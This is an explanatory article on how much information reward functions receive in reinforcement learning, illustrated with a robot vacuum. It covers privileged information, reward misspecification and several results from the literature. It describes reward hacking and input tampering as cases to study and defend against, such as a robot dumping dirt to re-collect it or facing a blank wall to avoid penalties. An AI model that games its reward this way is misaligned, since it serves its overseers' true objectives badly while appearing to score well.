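# How much information a reward function should be given

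## What a reward function reads and how a reward can be wrong

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, a reward function turns what it reads about that behaviour into a score, and a training algorithm adjusts the agent so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. An engineer may write the reward function by hand in a few lines of code. It may also be a neural network that has learned to score behaviour from people's comparisons (a reward model), or a program or second language model that marks the answers of a language model in training (a grader). In every case, somebody has to decide which facts, or reward inputs, the reward function may read. With too few inputs, the score leaves out things that people care about, but each added input is another possible source of error.

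### The loop, on a cleaning robot

An imaginary robot vacuum cleaner is in a living room. It has a camera at the front and a counter in the suction pipe that registers each patch of dirt that passes. It can drive, turn, run the suction and open its bin. Ten patches of dirt lie on the floor, one of them behind the sofa, and a vase stands in the robot's way. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) uses an office-cleaning robot to illustrate much the same accidents as this robot will have.

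The state is a full description of the room at one moment: where the robot is, where each patch of dirt is, what is in the bin, whether the vase is upright, whether anything covers the lens, and what time it is. An observation is the part of the state that reaches a sensor, here one camera image and one counter reading. The history is the sequence of observations and actions up to now, and the policy is the robot's rule for choosing its next action.

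At each step of the loop, the sensors deliver an observation and the policy picks an action based on the history. The room changes, because the robot has moved or a patch of dirt has gone, and the reward function outputs a number for that step. The return is the sum of these numbers over a run, often with a discount that makes later rewards count for less. Training changes the policy to increase the expected return, which is the average over all possible chance outcomes. The robot learns about cleaning only because some ways of driving around the room brought higher returns than others.

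*Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook, gives the standard account of this loop. In it, the policy sees the state itself, which must contain everything about the past that matters for the future. A single camera image seldom does, so the robot's policy needs the history. The chapter also places the boundary between agent and environment inside the robot's body. Anything the agent cannot change at will belongs to the environment, including the motors, the camera and the computation of reward, which is outside the agent because it defines the task. This works as a definition, but it fits a physical robot less well, because the reward program may get its information from a camera that the robot can point at the wall.

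### What exists, what the policy sees and what the reward sees

All six facts in the table are part of the state. The policy and the reward function may each have access to only some of them.

| Fact about the room | Policy | Reward function in a simulator | Reward function in a real house |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dirt in front of the camera | Yes, in the image | Yes | Yes, if a program can recognise dirt in the image |
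| Dirt behind the sofa | Not until the robot drives there | Yes | Not until the robot drives there |
| Dirt that has passed the suction pipe | Yes, from the counter | Yes | Yes, from the counter |
| Vase upright or broken | Only while in view | Yes | Only while in view, and with a program that recognises vases |
| Lens covered | Only as a dark image | Yes | Only as a dark image |
| Time of day | Only with a clock | Yes | Yes, from any clock |

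The reward function can have less information than the policy. If it reads only the suction counter, for example, it lacks the camera image that the policy has. During training, the reward function can also have information that the policy lacks, which is called privileged information.

This mostly happens in simulators, because a simulator has to store the position of every object to work out the next moment, and the reward function can simply look up whether the vase is upright. There is no such variable to look up in a real living room. According to *How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning; Lessons We've Learned* (2021), rewards are typically easy to specify in simulators and video games, but in the real world scoring the task can itself be a hard perception problem. Engineers have dealt with this by adding instruments, such as a motion sensor that measures the angle of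 a door and its handle, or a motion-capture system that measures how fast a four-legged robot walks. *The Ingredients of Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2020) lists two other solutions: a complete computer-vision system that finds the objects, and hand-made rules that extract a reward from pixels. It describes many of these solutions as manual and tedious.

A reward function can legitimately use privileged information, such as a simulator's variables, because the reward is needed only during training. Once the robot is in somebody's house, it can run on the policy alone, which doesn't need those variables. But as *Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth State* (2019) points out, a reward that depends on the true state restricts learning to the simulator and rules out fine-tuning after deployment.

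Using a fact in the reward function does not let the policy observe it. Suppose a simulator deducts points when a robot breaks a vase that is always outside its camera's view. The robot's observations don't show what caused the penalty, so the most it can learn is to be careful in that part of the room.

Robotics papers also use "privileged information" to mean extra information given to a critic, a second network that many algorithms train alongside the policy to predict how much reward is still to come. In the asymmetric version, as *Provable Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning with Privileged Information* (2024) describes it, the critic receives the state while the policy receives only the history. *PTLD* (2026), on robot manipulation with touch sensors, uses a critic of this sort. A critic only forecasts reward, so its inputs affect how well the policy learns but not what it is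 trained to do. *Informed Asymmetric Actor-Critic* (Ebi, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) shows that, in its framework, a critic can receive any signal that depends on the state without biasing the estimated direction in which training moves the policy. No comparable result could cover reward inputs in general, because changing them can change what the policy is trained to do.

### The true objective and its stand-in

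The householder's true objective is a clean floor and an undamaged room, whether or not anyone has written it down. The proxy reward is the function that training uses in place of the true objective. Reward misspecification is a mismatch between the two. Reward hacking is behaviour that raises the proxy reward while serving the true objective badly. A misspecified reward can therefore cause no trouble if training never produces a policy that encounters a situation where the proxy reward and the true objective differ.

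A reward function ranks outcomes by their return, and a person ranks them by preference. In *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, Knox calls a reward function perfectly aligned with a person when both rank outcomes, and gambles between outcomes, in the same order. In his driving example, a successful trip scores 10, staying parked scores 0 and a crash scores −50, which is the right order. But a gamble with a 90% chance of success and a 10% chance of a crash averages 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so the reward function ranks it above staying parked, while most people would rather stay parked.

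*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) formally defines a mismatch between a true reward and a proxy. The pair of rewards is hackable if the proxy ranks some policy π above another policy π′ while the true reward ranks π below π′. In symbols, J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′), where J₁ and J₂ are a policy's expected returns under the true reward and the proxy. One such pair of policies is enough to make the rewards hackable, so being unhackable is a demanding standard. The definition does not address whether training would ever move from one policy to the other.

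*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a different test, which compares a policy with a base policy, such as typical human driving in a traffic simulation. Hacking occurs when a policy optimised for a proxy that correlates with the true reward earns less true reward than the base policy. For the vacuum cleaner, the base policy might be its factory-set zigzag. A robot that chips the skirting board but leaves the householder better off than the zigzag did would not be hacking by this test, even though its reward may well be hackable in the sense of Skalse and colleagues. The looser definition above covers both ideas, so when someone claims that a system "hacked its reward", it helps to know which standard they are using.

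*Inverse Reward Design* (2017) proposes treating the proxy, the reward function a designer writes, as evidence about the reward the designer intended, interpreted in light of the situations the designer had in mind. Ordinary reinforcement learning optimizes the function as written.

### Four ways the inputs can go wrong

A sensible-looking reward for a simulated cleaning robot subtracts one point at every step for each patch of dirt still on the floor. One patch is left, and a vase stands between it and the robot. Driving round the vase takes four extra steps, which loses four more points. Driving through it loses no extra points, because the state of the vase is not among the reward function's inputs. The robot therefore gets a higher return by breaking the vase. Amodei and colleagues call this a negative side effect and distinguish it from reward hacking, since the robot has simply taken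 the shortest route and exploited no trick. They observe that an objective which covers one aspect of a large environment may implicitly express indifference to all the others. A designer who thinks of the vase can add it to the reward function, but rooms contain many other things the robot could damage, such as wall sockets and paintwork, and nobody can list them all.

Now suppose the reward has an input it does not need, the time of day. Few engineers would add that by hand, but it can enter more easily when a reward model learns from a householder's ratings of recorded runs. If most of the good runs happened in the morning, the model may treat the time of day as a sign of a clean floor, which makes it a distractor feature. The harm depends on what the robot controls. If every run starts and ends at fixed hours and the model simply adds a bonus for mornings, every policy gets the same bonus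 and their ranking does not change. If the robot can choose when to work, it will learn to work in the morning whether or not the dirt arrives then. And if the time of day has taken some of the weight that belonged to the dirt, cleaning earns less reward than it should. Amodei and colleagues give a related example. A cleaning robot's success may ordinarily increase with the amount of bleach it uses, but a robot whose reward depends on bleach can pour it down the drain.

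A designer can also choose the right input and use it badly. Suppose the robot gets one point for each patch of dirt it picks up. Russell and Norvig's textbook chapter *Intelligent Agents* points out that the best plan over an eight-hour shift is then to clean up the dirt, dump it on the floor and clean it up again. If each round takes our robot twenty minutes, it can fit 24 rounds into the shift and score 240 points, against 10 for cleaning the room once and stopping. The chapter recommends giving a point for every clean square at every time step, which rewards the condition of the floor. A smaller change that would also work here is to subtract a point for each patch the robot puts back. The gains and losses of each dumping round would then cancel, and the robot could never score more than the original ten points in a shift. All three rewards are based on how much dirt is on the floor from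 one step to the next, but the first trains the robot to dump dirt it has already collected.

The last fault appears when the robot leaves the simulator. Its reward is still minus one per dirty patch per step, but the count now comes from the camera. If all ten patches are in view and the robot clears one per step, the penalties are 9, 8, 7 and so on down to 0, for a return of −45. A robot that immediately turns to face a blank wall gets 0, the highest possible return. The fault lies in the source of the count. In the simulator, the same formula used a stored map of the dirt, which turning the camera did not change. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) count the mechanism that collects the sensory data as part of the reward process, alongside the reward function itself. They use the term RF-input tampering, or input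 tampering for short, for cases where an agent corrupts the data before it reaches the reward function. It is hard to say whether turning to face the wall is tampering or just a movement that happens to earn a high reward, but the patches stay dirty either way.

### What one more input can do

Adding an input to a reward function can fix an omission, but the input may also be irrelevant, be used in a badly written term, or arrive through a channel that the agent can alter. Whether the fix is worth the new risks depends a good deal on where the input comes from.

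Suppose a robot has broken a vase, and its designer wants the reward to discourage it from breaking another. In a simulator, the designer can do this by adding one variable and a weight, but the weight can be wrong. Going around the vase loses the robot four points, so it takes the detour if the penalty for breaking the vase is 50 but still goes through the vase if the penalty is 3. In a real house, the designer also needs a detector, a program that looks for vases in the camera image. If all the pictures of broken vases in its training data were taken in the evening, the detector may respond to lamplight instead. If the reward gives a point for every step with an upright vase in view, the robot can collect points by staying in front of one. If the reward instead deducts points when the detector finds fragments, the robot can break the vase and avoid the penalty by keeping its camera pointed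 away from the fragments.

The designer first decides whether the function will score states, actions or whole histories, because that determines which facts can be inputs. The designer then compares the inputs with everything the true objective depends on, looks for gaps, and decides how each input that stays will affect the score. Where a simulator supplies the full state, an engineer can write the terms by hand. Where nobody can write them down, a reward model has to learn them from human judgements, and the designer has to choose which features it may learn from. Where the facts come only from sensors or from a person with a partial view, the designer has to consider how the agent could interfere with each channel. Language models raise the same choices, including what a grader should see besides the answer and whether it should read the chain of thought, the reasoning text that the model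 writes before answering. Testing comes last, but the simplest tests can be done before training starts, by calculating the reward for a couple of imagined runs, such as one where a robot cleans and one where it faces the wall.

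## Choosing between states, actions and histories as inputs

The narrowest reward function, R(s), depends only on the current state. The robot vacuum cleaner's penalty of one point per dirty patch has this form. R(s, a) also includes the action, so it can penalize the robot for running its suction where there is nothing to pick up. R(s, a, s′) adds the next state, s′, so it can give a point for a dirty patch that disappears during the step. These three are Markovian rewards, because the reward for a step depends on that step alone. A history-based reward can use everything the robot has observed and done so far, for example to deduct points when the robot mops a floor it hasn't yet vacuumed.

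Suppose an engineer simplifies the room to 10 states and gives the robot 4 actions. R(s) then has 10 values to set, R(s, a) has 10 × 4 = 40, and R(s, a, s′) has up to 10 × 4 × 10 = 400, though many of those transitions can't happen. If the state and action fully determined the next state, only 40 transitions would be possible. Setting a separate value for every history of five state-action pairs would require 40⁵, or about 102 million values. That is too many to set by hand, so a designer would write a rule that covers many histories at once or train a network to score them. But the rule can be wrong about any of those histories, and the network will have seen very few of them. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, give this growth as one reason to doubt that general history-based rewards are a reasonable target for learning.

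### Averaging out the next state

R(s, a, s′) has more values than R(s, a), but as long as the environment keeps behaving in the same way, the extra input does not change how policies rank. A designer can replace each reward by its average over the possible next states:

R̄(s, a) = Σ T(s′ | s, a) R(s, a, s′)

The sum runs over all next states s′, and T(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to s′. These probabilities are the environment's dynamics.

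Suppose a cable lies across the robot's path. Driving over it works 90% of the time, for a reward of 2, and ends in a tangle 10% of the time, for a reward of −8. The average is 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 8 = 1, so a fixed reward of 1 for driving over the cable can replace both rewards. This changes the scores of single runs but not the expected return of any policy.

The flat reward was calculated from the old odds of a tangle. If the householder buys a thinner cable and half of all crossings now end in a tangle, the original reward averages 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 8 = −3, which would train the robot to take a short detour. The flat reward is still 1, so the robot keeps crossing the cable and getting tangled. An engineer runs the same risk by averaging rewards in a simulator and then using the averaged reward to fine-tune the robot in a real house.

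### Tasks that no Markovian reward can express

Abel and colleagues asked which tasks a designer can express with a Markovian reward in an environment with finitely many states and actions. They considered three ways of stating a task. The designer can give a set of acceptable policies, which must all tie for the highest expected return while every other policy gets less. The designer can also compare some pairs of policies, saying which is better or that they are equal. Finally, the designer can rank trajectories, which are sequences of states and actions of a fixed length, for example to prefer runs that reach the goal safely within thirty steps. Abel and colleagues prove that each kind includes tasks that no Markovian reward captures.

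One of their examples has two states and two actions, and the task is to use each action in exactly one state. In a household version, a robot passes through the kitchen and then the hall, once each, and can vacuum or mop in either room. The householder wants one room vacuumed and the other mopped, and doesn't mind which is which. The state records only which room the robot is in. Vacuuming and mopping earn rewards Kv and Km in the kitchen, and Hv and Hm in the hall. The two plans the householder wants earn Kv + Hm and Km + Hv, while the two unwanted plans earn Kv + Hv and Km + Hm. The combined reward of the two wanted plans equals that of the two unwanted plans, so the wanted plans cannot both score higher than the unwanted ones, whatever the four numbers are. Letting the reward function also read the next state doesn't help, because the robot moves to the same place whichever action it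 takes.

Another of their examples is a grid on which the agent should always move in the same direction, whichever direction that is. If the state is just the agent's position, no Markovian reward puts the four policies "always left", "always right", "always up" and "always down" above all the others.

Some tasks fail only because the definition requires all acceptable plans to tie exactly. Suppose the householder is content if the robot vacuums at least one of the two rooms. Three of the four plans are then acceptable, and any reward that makes those three tie for first place makes the fourth tie with them. But one point per vacuumed room scores the plans 2, 1, 1 and 0, so every acceptable plan beats the bad one. Abel and colleagues treated this looser standard separately and found that it could be met in many more cases.

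Their algorithm decides whether a Markovian reward exists for a task by using the linearity of a policy's expected return in the reward values. The return is the sum of these values, each multiplied by the discounted number of times the policy is expected to collect it. The algorithm computes these expected counts for every acceptable policy and for every near miss, meaning a policy that differs from an acceptable one by a single action. It then searches for reward values that give all acceptable policies the same return and every near miss a return lower by at least a margin ε, with ε as large as possible. This is a linear program, a type of optimisation problem that computers solve efficiently. If the largest ε is above zero, the solution is a reward function for the task. Otherwise, no Markovian reward expresses the task. The efficiency depends on letting rewards take any real value. If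 they must come from a finite set, a version of the problem is NP-hard, so no efficient method is known.

The algorithm needs the exact dynamics and a list of acceptable policies, and even 10 states with 4 actions allow 4¹⁰ deterministic policies, or about a million. It is therefore more useful for studying where Markovian rewards fail than for programming a household robot. Abel and colleagues ran it on batches of 200 random sets of acceptable policies, mostly in environments with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, no Markovian reward function could express some of the sets, and failures became more common as the policies within a set grew more different from one another. People don't choose real tasks at random, so these rates are weak evidence of how often a real task would fail.

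A designer who knows which fact about the past matters can get round the kitchen-and-hall problem by adding that fact to the state. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) stresses that the limits described by Abel and colleagues apply to rewards that are Markovian in the environment's own state space. If the state also records whether the robot vacuumed or mopped the kitchen, a Markovian reward function can reward it for doing the other job in the hall. Adding this one yes-or-no fact doubles the 10 states to 20 and the 40 values of R(s, a) to 80, still far fewer than 102 million.

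Another option is to keep several scores at once. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that every set of deterministic policies can be characterised by some set of Markovian rewards. In the household example, one score could count vacuumed rooms and another mopped rooms, and only the wanted plans would get at least one point on each. But ordinary reinforcement learning maximises a single sum, so the designer would need a training method that can handle two scores.

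### A reward for one exact history

A history-based reward function takes the full record of the agent's observations and actions as input. Everitt and colleagues point out that this record shows whether the agent has followed a given deterministic policy so far, so the designer can reward the agent only for as long as it has followed that policy. If some deterministic policy reliably does the task, there must be a history-based reward function that encourages the task without rewarding input tampering.

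Their example is a grid on which an agent should push diamonds into a goal area. The agent can visit certain squares to add fake diamonds to its own field of view, and a reward that counts the diamonds in the latest observation will count the fakes. The history-based alternative gives a reward only if the agent takes one step up, then one step to the right, and then stops, so fake diamonds can't increase it. These moves happen to be the best way to deliver the real diamond.

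Everitt and colleagues concede that this is no use in practice, because programming the policy directly would usually be easier. For the vacuum cleaner, the designer would have to write down the right drive for every arrangement of dirt, which training the robot was mainly meant to avoid. They instead want a reward that detects when the task is finished and leaves the agent to find an efficient way of finishing it. Their result shows that a suitable reward exists among the history-based ones, but it doesn't help the designer find one that is shorter than the policy itself. The result also requires the robot's observations to differ at some point between a clean floor and a dirty one. If they never do, no policy can reliably clean and no record of the run will show whether it did.

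Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, has made a related point about utility functions, which can score a whole history. Coherence arguments hold that an agent does worse by its own preferences unless it acts as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function. Some people infer from this that advanced AI will be goal-directed. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, explains goal-directed behaviour as consistently doing whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely. Shah objects that any behaviour maximises some utility function. In Grace's retelling, even a creature that just twitches on the ground does this, since its utility function might give 1 to exactly those twitches. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* states that whatever an agent has done, it could have a utility function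 that rates that history above every other.

One reply is to require the utility function to value the same state of affairs equally whenever it occurs. Such a function can't be fitted to an arbitrary string of twitches, so being a maximiser rules out some behaviour. Another reply is that nobody would build a machine to twitch. Shah agrees, but says that this argument relies on facts about the people who build AI and not on the coherence arguments. Grace disagrees with Shah's conclusion and argues that coherence arguments do imply a force towards goal-directed behaviour.

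The first reply is the most useful for reward design. A designer who writes "one point per clean square at each step" rules out many rankings of behaviour, including any that favour a particular route for its own sake, so the robot can be left to find the route. A reward that can assign any value to each history rules out no rankings until someone chooses the values.

### Rewards that survive a change of dynamics

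Leaving inputs out can also help when the robot has to work in more than one place. Abel and colleagues prove that even when a Markovian reward can express a task in each of several environments, there may be no single Markovian reward that expresses it in all of them. A designer who is not sure which house the robot will work in therefore cannot assume that a reward that is correct in one house will be correct in another.

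Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied this problem for rewards inferred from demonstrations. Inverse reinforcement learning takes recordings of an expert and looks for a reward function under which the expert's behaviour would be optimal. Many reward functions will fit. In particular, adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward at every step leaves the optimal policy unchanged, for any function Φ of the state, where γ is the discount factor. Engineers sometimes add such a term to speed up training, but the demonstrations don't reveal whether an inferred reward contains one.

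Suppose a robot reaches its charging dock by turning left at a junction, and the inferred reward contains a Φ of 5 at the junction and 6 one square to the left. With no discounting, a reward that takes only the state and action as inputs has to include this difference as a bonus of 1 for driving left at the junction. The householder then blocks the left-hand passage with a bookcase. The robot drives left, hits the bookcase, stays at the junction and collects the bonus again at every step. This happens because the reward encodes the old layout, in which the bonus was harmless. If the reward had also taken the actual next state as an input, the bonus would have been 5 − 5 = 0.

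The method that Fu and colleagues propose trains two networks against each other. A discriminator learns to tell the expert's steps from the robot's, and the robot's policy learns to produce steps that the discriminator mistakes for the expert's. The discriminator gives each step a score, f, and turns it into a probability that the step is the expert's:

f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

D(s, a, s′) = exp(f) / (exp(f) + π(a | s))

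Here π(a | s) is the probability that the current policy takes action a in state s. The function h can absorb shaping terms, and the engineer keeps g, which takes only the state as input, as the reward. If the dynamics are deterministic and the true reward depends only on the state, g at its optimum equals the true reward plus a constant. Fu and colleagues also prove a more general result. If the true and learned rewards both depend only on the state, and the learned reward gives an optimal policy in the training environment, it also gives one under any other dynamics. The proof assumes that any two states in the training environment can be linked by a chain in which both states in each neighbouring pair can be reached in one step from some common state.

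They also claim the converse, that a reward that works under all dynamics must depend only on the state. This seems too strong, because a shaping term that depends on the actual next state as well as s doesn't change the optimal policy under any dynamics, as the bookcase example suggests. The case against extra inputs is stronger for actions than for next states.

Fu and colleagues tested the method on two changes to the environment. In the first, a point had to reach a target in a small maze. It had to go left around a wall during training, and they moved the wall for the test so that it could only go right. In the second, a simulated four-legged "ant" learned to run forwards, and they shrank and disabled its two front legs for the test. In each case they inferred a reward in the original environment and used it to train a new policy in the changed one. They compared the method with GAN-GCL,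 an earlier adversarial method that scores whole trajectories, and GAIL, which imitates the expert without producing a reusable reward, so its old policy had to be reused unchanged. The scores are means over five runs, and higher is better.

| Method | What the reward reads | Changed maze | Disabled ant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fu and colleagues' method | State and action | −31.2 | −41.4 |
| Fu and colleagues' method | State only | −8.82 | 130.3 |
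| GAN-GCL | State and action | −40.2 | −44.8 |
| GAN-GCL | State only | −41.8 | −43.4 |
| GAIL, old policy | No reward carried over | −29.9 | −58.8 |
| Training on the true reward | The true reward's own inputs | −8.45 | 315.5 |

In the maze, removing the action from the inputs raised the score almost to that achieved by training on the true reward. The state-action version had learned to reward the old path, which was now blocked. The ant with the state-only reward turned to face forwards and crawled on its two back legs, while the ants trained by the other inference methods did not move forward at all. The state-only ant's score of 130.3 was still well under half of what the true reward achieved. Removing the action did not help GAN-GCL, which had learned poorly even before the change. Restricting the reward's inputs is therefore not enough by itself, and two environments are limited evidence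 for a general conclusion.

When training and test conditions were the same, the state-only version scored lower on all four benchmark tasks. The difference was small on three of them, such as 136.4 against 139.1 on a swimming robot. On Half-Cheetah, a running robot, the state-only version scored 891.9, while the version that also took actions as input scored 1839.8 and the expert scored 1811.2. One possible reason is that a runner's reward often includes a penalty for effort at the joints, which depends on actions.

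A state-only reward, R(s), leaves out things like effort. It gives two actions the same score whenever they lead from one state to the same next state. It can't discourage a robot from sounding its alarm for no reason, pressing a disconnected emergency stop, or using full suction on a bare floor unless the action changes something in the state. The designer can sometimes add a variable that does change. If the state includes the battery level, a penalty for low charge will account for most of the effort of full suction without taking the action as an input. This may cause a new problem, since the robot could also save battery by cleaning less.

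*Adversarial Imitation via Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) uses a reward that reads both state and action and still aims for one that transfers. It learns a separate potential function for the shaping term, based on empowerment, which is roughly how much influence an agent's actions have over what happens next. This is consistent with the proofs of Fu and colleagues, which give conditions under which a state-only reward is sure to transfer but do not show that a reward that also reads the action must fail in any particular case.

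### Narrowing the set of possible rewards

A state-only reward belongs to a restricted class, a set of reward functions that the designer allows the learning algorithm to choose from. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives a general analysis of how such a restriction affects inferring a reward from behaviour. One of its models is a demonstrator who takes better actions more often but not always. The paper shows that two rewards produce the same behaviour in this demonstrator exactly when they differ by shaping terms of the kind above and by a change that moves reward between possible next states while keeping the average for each state and action the same.

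Neither change matters in the environment where the demonstrations took place, because both rewards rank all policies in the same order there. The two can differ elsewhere, as in the cable example. When a tenth of crossings end in a tangle, a reward of 2 for a clean crossing and −8 for a tangle averages 1, and so does a reward of 0 for a clean crossing and 10 for a tangle. No demonstration in the original room can distinguish these two rewards, although the second one gives the robot more for getting tangled. With the thinner cable, half of crossings end in a tangle, and the rewards average −3 and 5.

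Skalse and Abate prove that the guarantee disappears after any change in the dynamics, however small. Their measure of how differently two rewards rank policies has a maximum of 1, and each group of indistinguishable rewards has a spread of 1 once the dynamics change. The cable example makes this less surprising. Rewards of 101 for a clean crossing and −899 for a tangle still average 1 at the original odds, but the average drops to −9 if the chance of a tangle rises by one percentage point, to 11%. The data do not rule out rewards this extreme.

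Restricting the class of reward functions can exclude shaping terms. If the true reward and every candidate are functions of state and action only, they cannot depend on the next state as shaping terms do, so the proof no longer applies. But such a reward can contain shaping terms averaged over next states, so the robot may still push against the bookcase. A class of state-only rewards excludes these too, under the conditions that Fu and colleagues set out. Skalse and Abate mention another class, rewards that are nonzero for only one transition, in which no two functions differ by shaping.

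The true reward must belong to the restricted class, and the algorithm must never return a reward outside it. Skalse and Abate's negative results about changed environments mostly stand if only one of these conditions holds, and they describe the overall picture as largely unchanged even when both do. The first condition is harder to check because it concerns what the demonstrator cares about. Suppose a parent steers a robot vacuum through the nursery with the suction off because the baby is asleep. If the state records only the robot's position and the dirt, a state-only reward cannot express the parent's wish for quiet. The algorithm may instead infer a smaller penalty for dirt in the nursery, and the robot will then leave that room dirty even after the baby has woken up.

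## What happens when the reward leaves out something that matters

The parent in the nursery wanted quiet, but a reward function that depends only on the robot's position and the dirt gives a silent house and a noisy one the same score. This gap does no harm as long as the robot has no reason to change the missing variable. If the robot could clean silently, for example, the reward would not need a term for noise. The gap causes trouble when the robot can earn more reward by sacrificing something the reward leaves out, such as quiet, money or an intact vase. A reward model trained on ratings can have the same gap, and so can a person who rates the robot without seeing the whole house.

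### Twelve hours in one house

Suppose a household has 12 hours between breakfast and bedtime. The robot vacuums for x1 of them and mops for x2, and the house is quiet for the remaining x3. The household's true utility, a number for how well the day suits them, is

U = √x1 + √x2 + 2√x3

Because of the square roots, each extra hour of anything adds less utility than the hour before. The robot starts the day switched off, so all 12 hours are quiet and the utility is 2√12, or 6.93. Running reduces the robot's reward by a tiny amount, so it stays off unless running also earns some reward.

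The designer starts with a reward of one point per hour of vacuuming, up to four hours, which is min(x1, 4). The robot vacuums for four hours and then stops. The day's utility is √4 + 2√8 = 7.66, which is better than leaving the robot off, even though the reward doesn't depend on mopping or quiet.

The kitchen floor is still sticky, so the designer adds mopping to the reward, which becomes 2·min(x1, 4) + x2. The robot now vacuums for four hours and mops for the other eight, and the house is never quiet. Utility drops to √4 + √8 = 4.83, so the household would be better off not using the robot.

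| Reward | Vacuuming | Mopping | Quiet | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (robot off) | 0 | 0 | 12 | 6.93 |
| min(x1, 4) | 4 | 0 | 8 | 7.66 |
| 2·min(x1, 4) + x2 | 4 | 8 | 0 | 4.83 |
| The true utility itself | 2 | 2 | 8 | 8.49 |

Adding a correct input to the reward can make matters worse while another input is still missing. The household does value mopping, and with everything else equal, more of it is always better. But even if the designer had added √x2, exactly as it appears in the true utility, the robot would still have mopped for eight hours, because another hour of mopping always adds to the reward and an hour of quiet adds nothing. Under the old reward, the robot had no use for the last eight hours of the day, and the new input gave it one.

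A cap would have limited the damage. If mopping beyond four hours also adds no reward, the robot leaves four hours of quiet and the utility is 8.00. Capping each job at two hours produces the best possible day. But the designer can only choose two hours by weighing cleaning against quiet, so the caps implicitly include a judgement about the missing variable. They will be wrong on a day when the baby is ill and quiet is worth more.

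### When optimisation is bound to do damage

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, analysed this kind of trade-off in general. In their model, the world has L attributes, and a person wants more of each. The proxy depends on only J of them, where J < L. The robot can only reach states s where C(s) ≤ 0. C rises with every attribute, so the robot eventually cannot increase one without reducing another. In the household, C is x1 + x2 + x3 − 12. Each attribute has a minimum value. The model's only assumptions about the robot's behaviour are that it changes the world gradually and pushes the proxy towards its maximum.

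Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the proxy always rises when any of its J attributes rises, and the world eventually settles down, then every attribute left out of the proxy ends at its minimum. If the house still had an hour of quiet, the robot could use some of it for a job that earns reward, so the world would not have settled. This argument doesn't apply to the reward min(x1, 4), which stops rising at four hours. It still applies to the version with mopping, because the reward only needs to keep rising with one of its inputs.

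An attribute at its minimum may be tolerable, so a second theorem gives the conditions for real damage. First, for every level of utility u, the feasible states with utility of at least u must form a closed and bounded set. Loosely, a large enough change in any direction makes the world either impossible or unpleasant. Second, at least one attribute outside the proxy must be able to fall far enough. True utility then ends up below any given level, whichever J attributes the designer chose and however the robot optimises. The household's loss is limited because quiet cannot fall below zero hours.

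Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell explain when to expect this using an attribute's sensitivity, which is the extra utility it brings per unit of the shared resource:

sensitivity of attribute i = (∂U/∂sᵢ) / (∂C/∂sᵢ)

An hour of vacuuming has a sensitivity of 1/(2√x1), and an hour of quiet has 1/√x3. If each attribute's sensitivity shrinks towards zero as the attribute increases, the closed-and-bounded condition holds, given some technical assumptions about how utility and costs add up. Such diminishing returns are common, which makes the theorem worrying.

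The paper's example is a system that recommends content. The designer cares equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The squares of the four attributes can add up to at most 100. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being extremely hard, so the proxy includes only revenue and engagement quality. As the system optimises, true utility first rises and then falls below its starting value, and the same happens when the proxy uses any other pair of attributes. If no attribute can go below zero, the proxy is highest when revenue and engagement quality are each √50, or about 7.1, and the other two are zero, for a total of 14.1. Setting all four to 5 would give a total of 20.

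It is unclear how much of this applies to real systems. The NeurIPS meta-review of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020) lists whether the results apply to current real-world settings among the reviewers' concerns. The theorem describes optimisation that continues indefinitely in a world where every gain eventually comes at the expense of something else. Actual training stops at some point, and early gains may not come at the expense of anything else, since the recommender's utility did rise at first.

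### Freezing what the reward omits, or changing the reward

One of the two remedies Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose is for the robot to keep every attribute outside the proxy at its current value. The designer then defines the proxy as the true utility with those values fixed, so any gain in the proxy is also a gain in true utility.

Holding constant everything the proxy leaves out is safe, but it can also be useless. If the proxy measures only vacuuming, the robot has to preserve all 12 hours of quiet and can never start. It does better if the day is initially split into six hours of mopping and six of quiet, and the proxy measures both vacuuming and mopping. The robot can then turn three hours of mopping into vacuuming, which raises utility from 7.35 to 8.36. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also concede that it is difficult for a robot to hold constant a long list of things that nobody has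 written down.

Their other remedy is to update the proxy repeatedly. A person inspects the world at regular intervals and gives the robot a new proxy, keeps the old one or switches the robot off. This alone guarantees nothing, because the robot might severely reduce an omitted attribute for a tiny gain before the first inspection. In the worst case, the person can do no better than switch the robot off at once. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an efficient robot, which reduces an omitted attribute only as far as necessary to increase the attributes the proxy includes. They prove that if the proxy includes the J attributes with the highest sensitivities, small improvements in the proxy also improve true utility.

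Suppose the household robot has vacuumed and mopped for an hour each. The sensitivity of both jobs is 0.50, against 0.32 for quiet, so the person lets the robot continue. After two hours of each, all three sensitivities are 0.35 and the robot should stop. After three hours of each, the sensitivity of both jobs has fallen to 0.29 and that of quiet has risen to 0.41, so more cleaning does harm. The person has to check often enough to stop the robot after about two hours of each job, and the off switch has to work.

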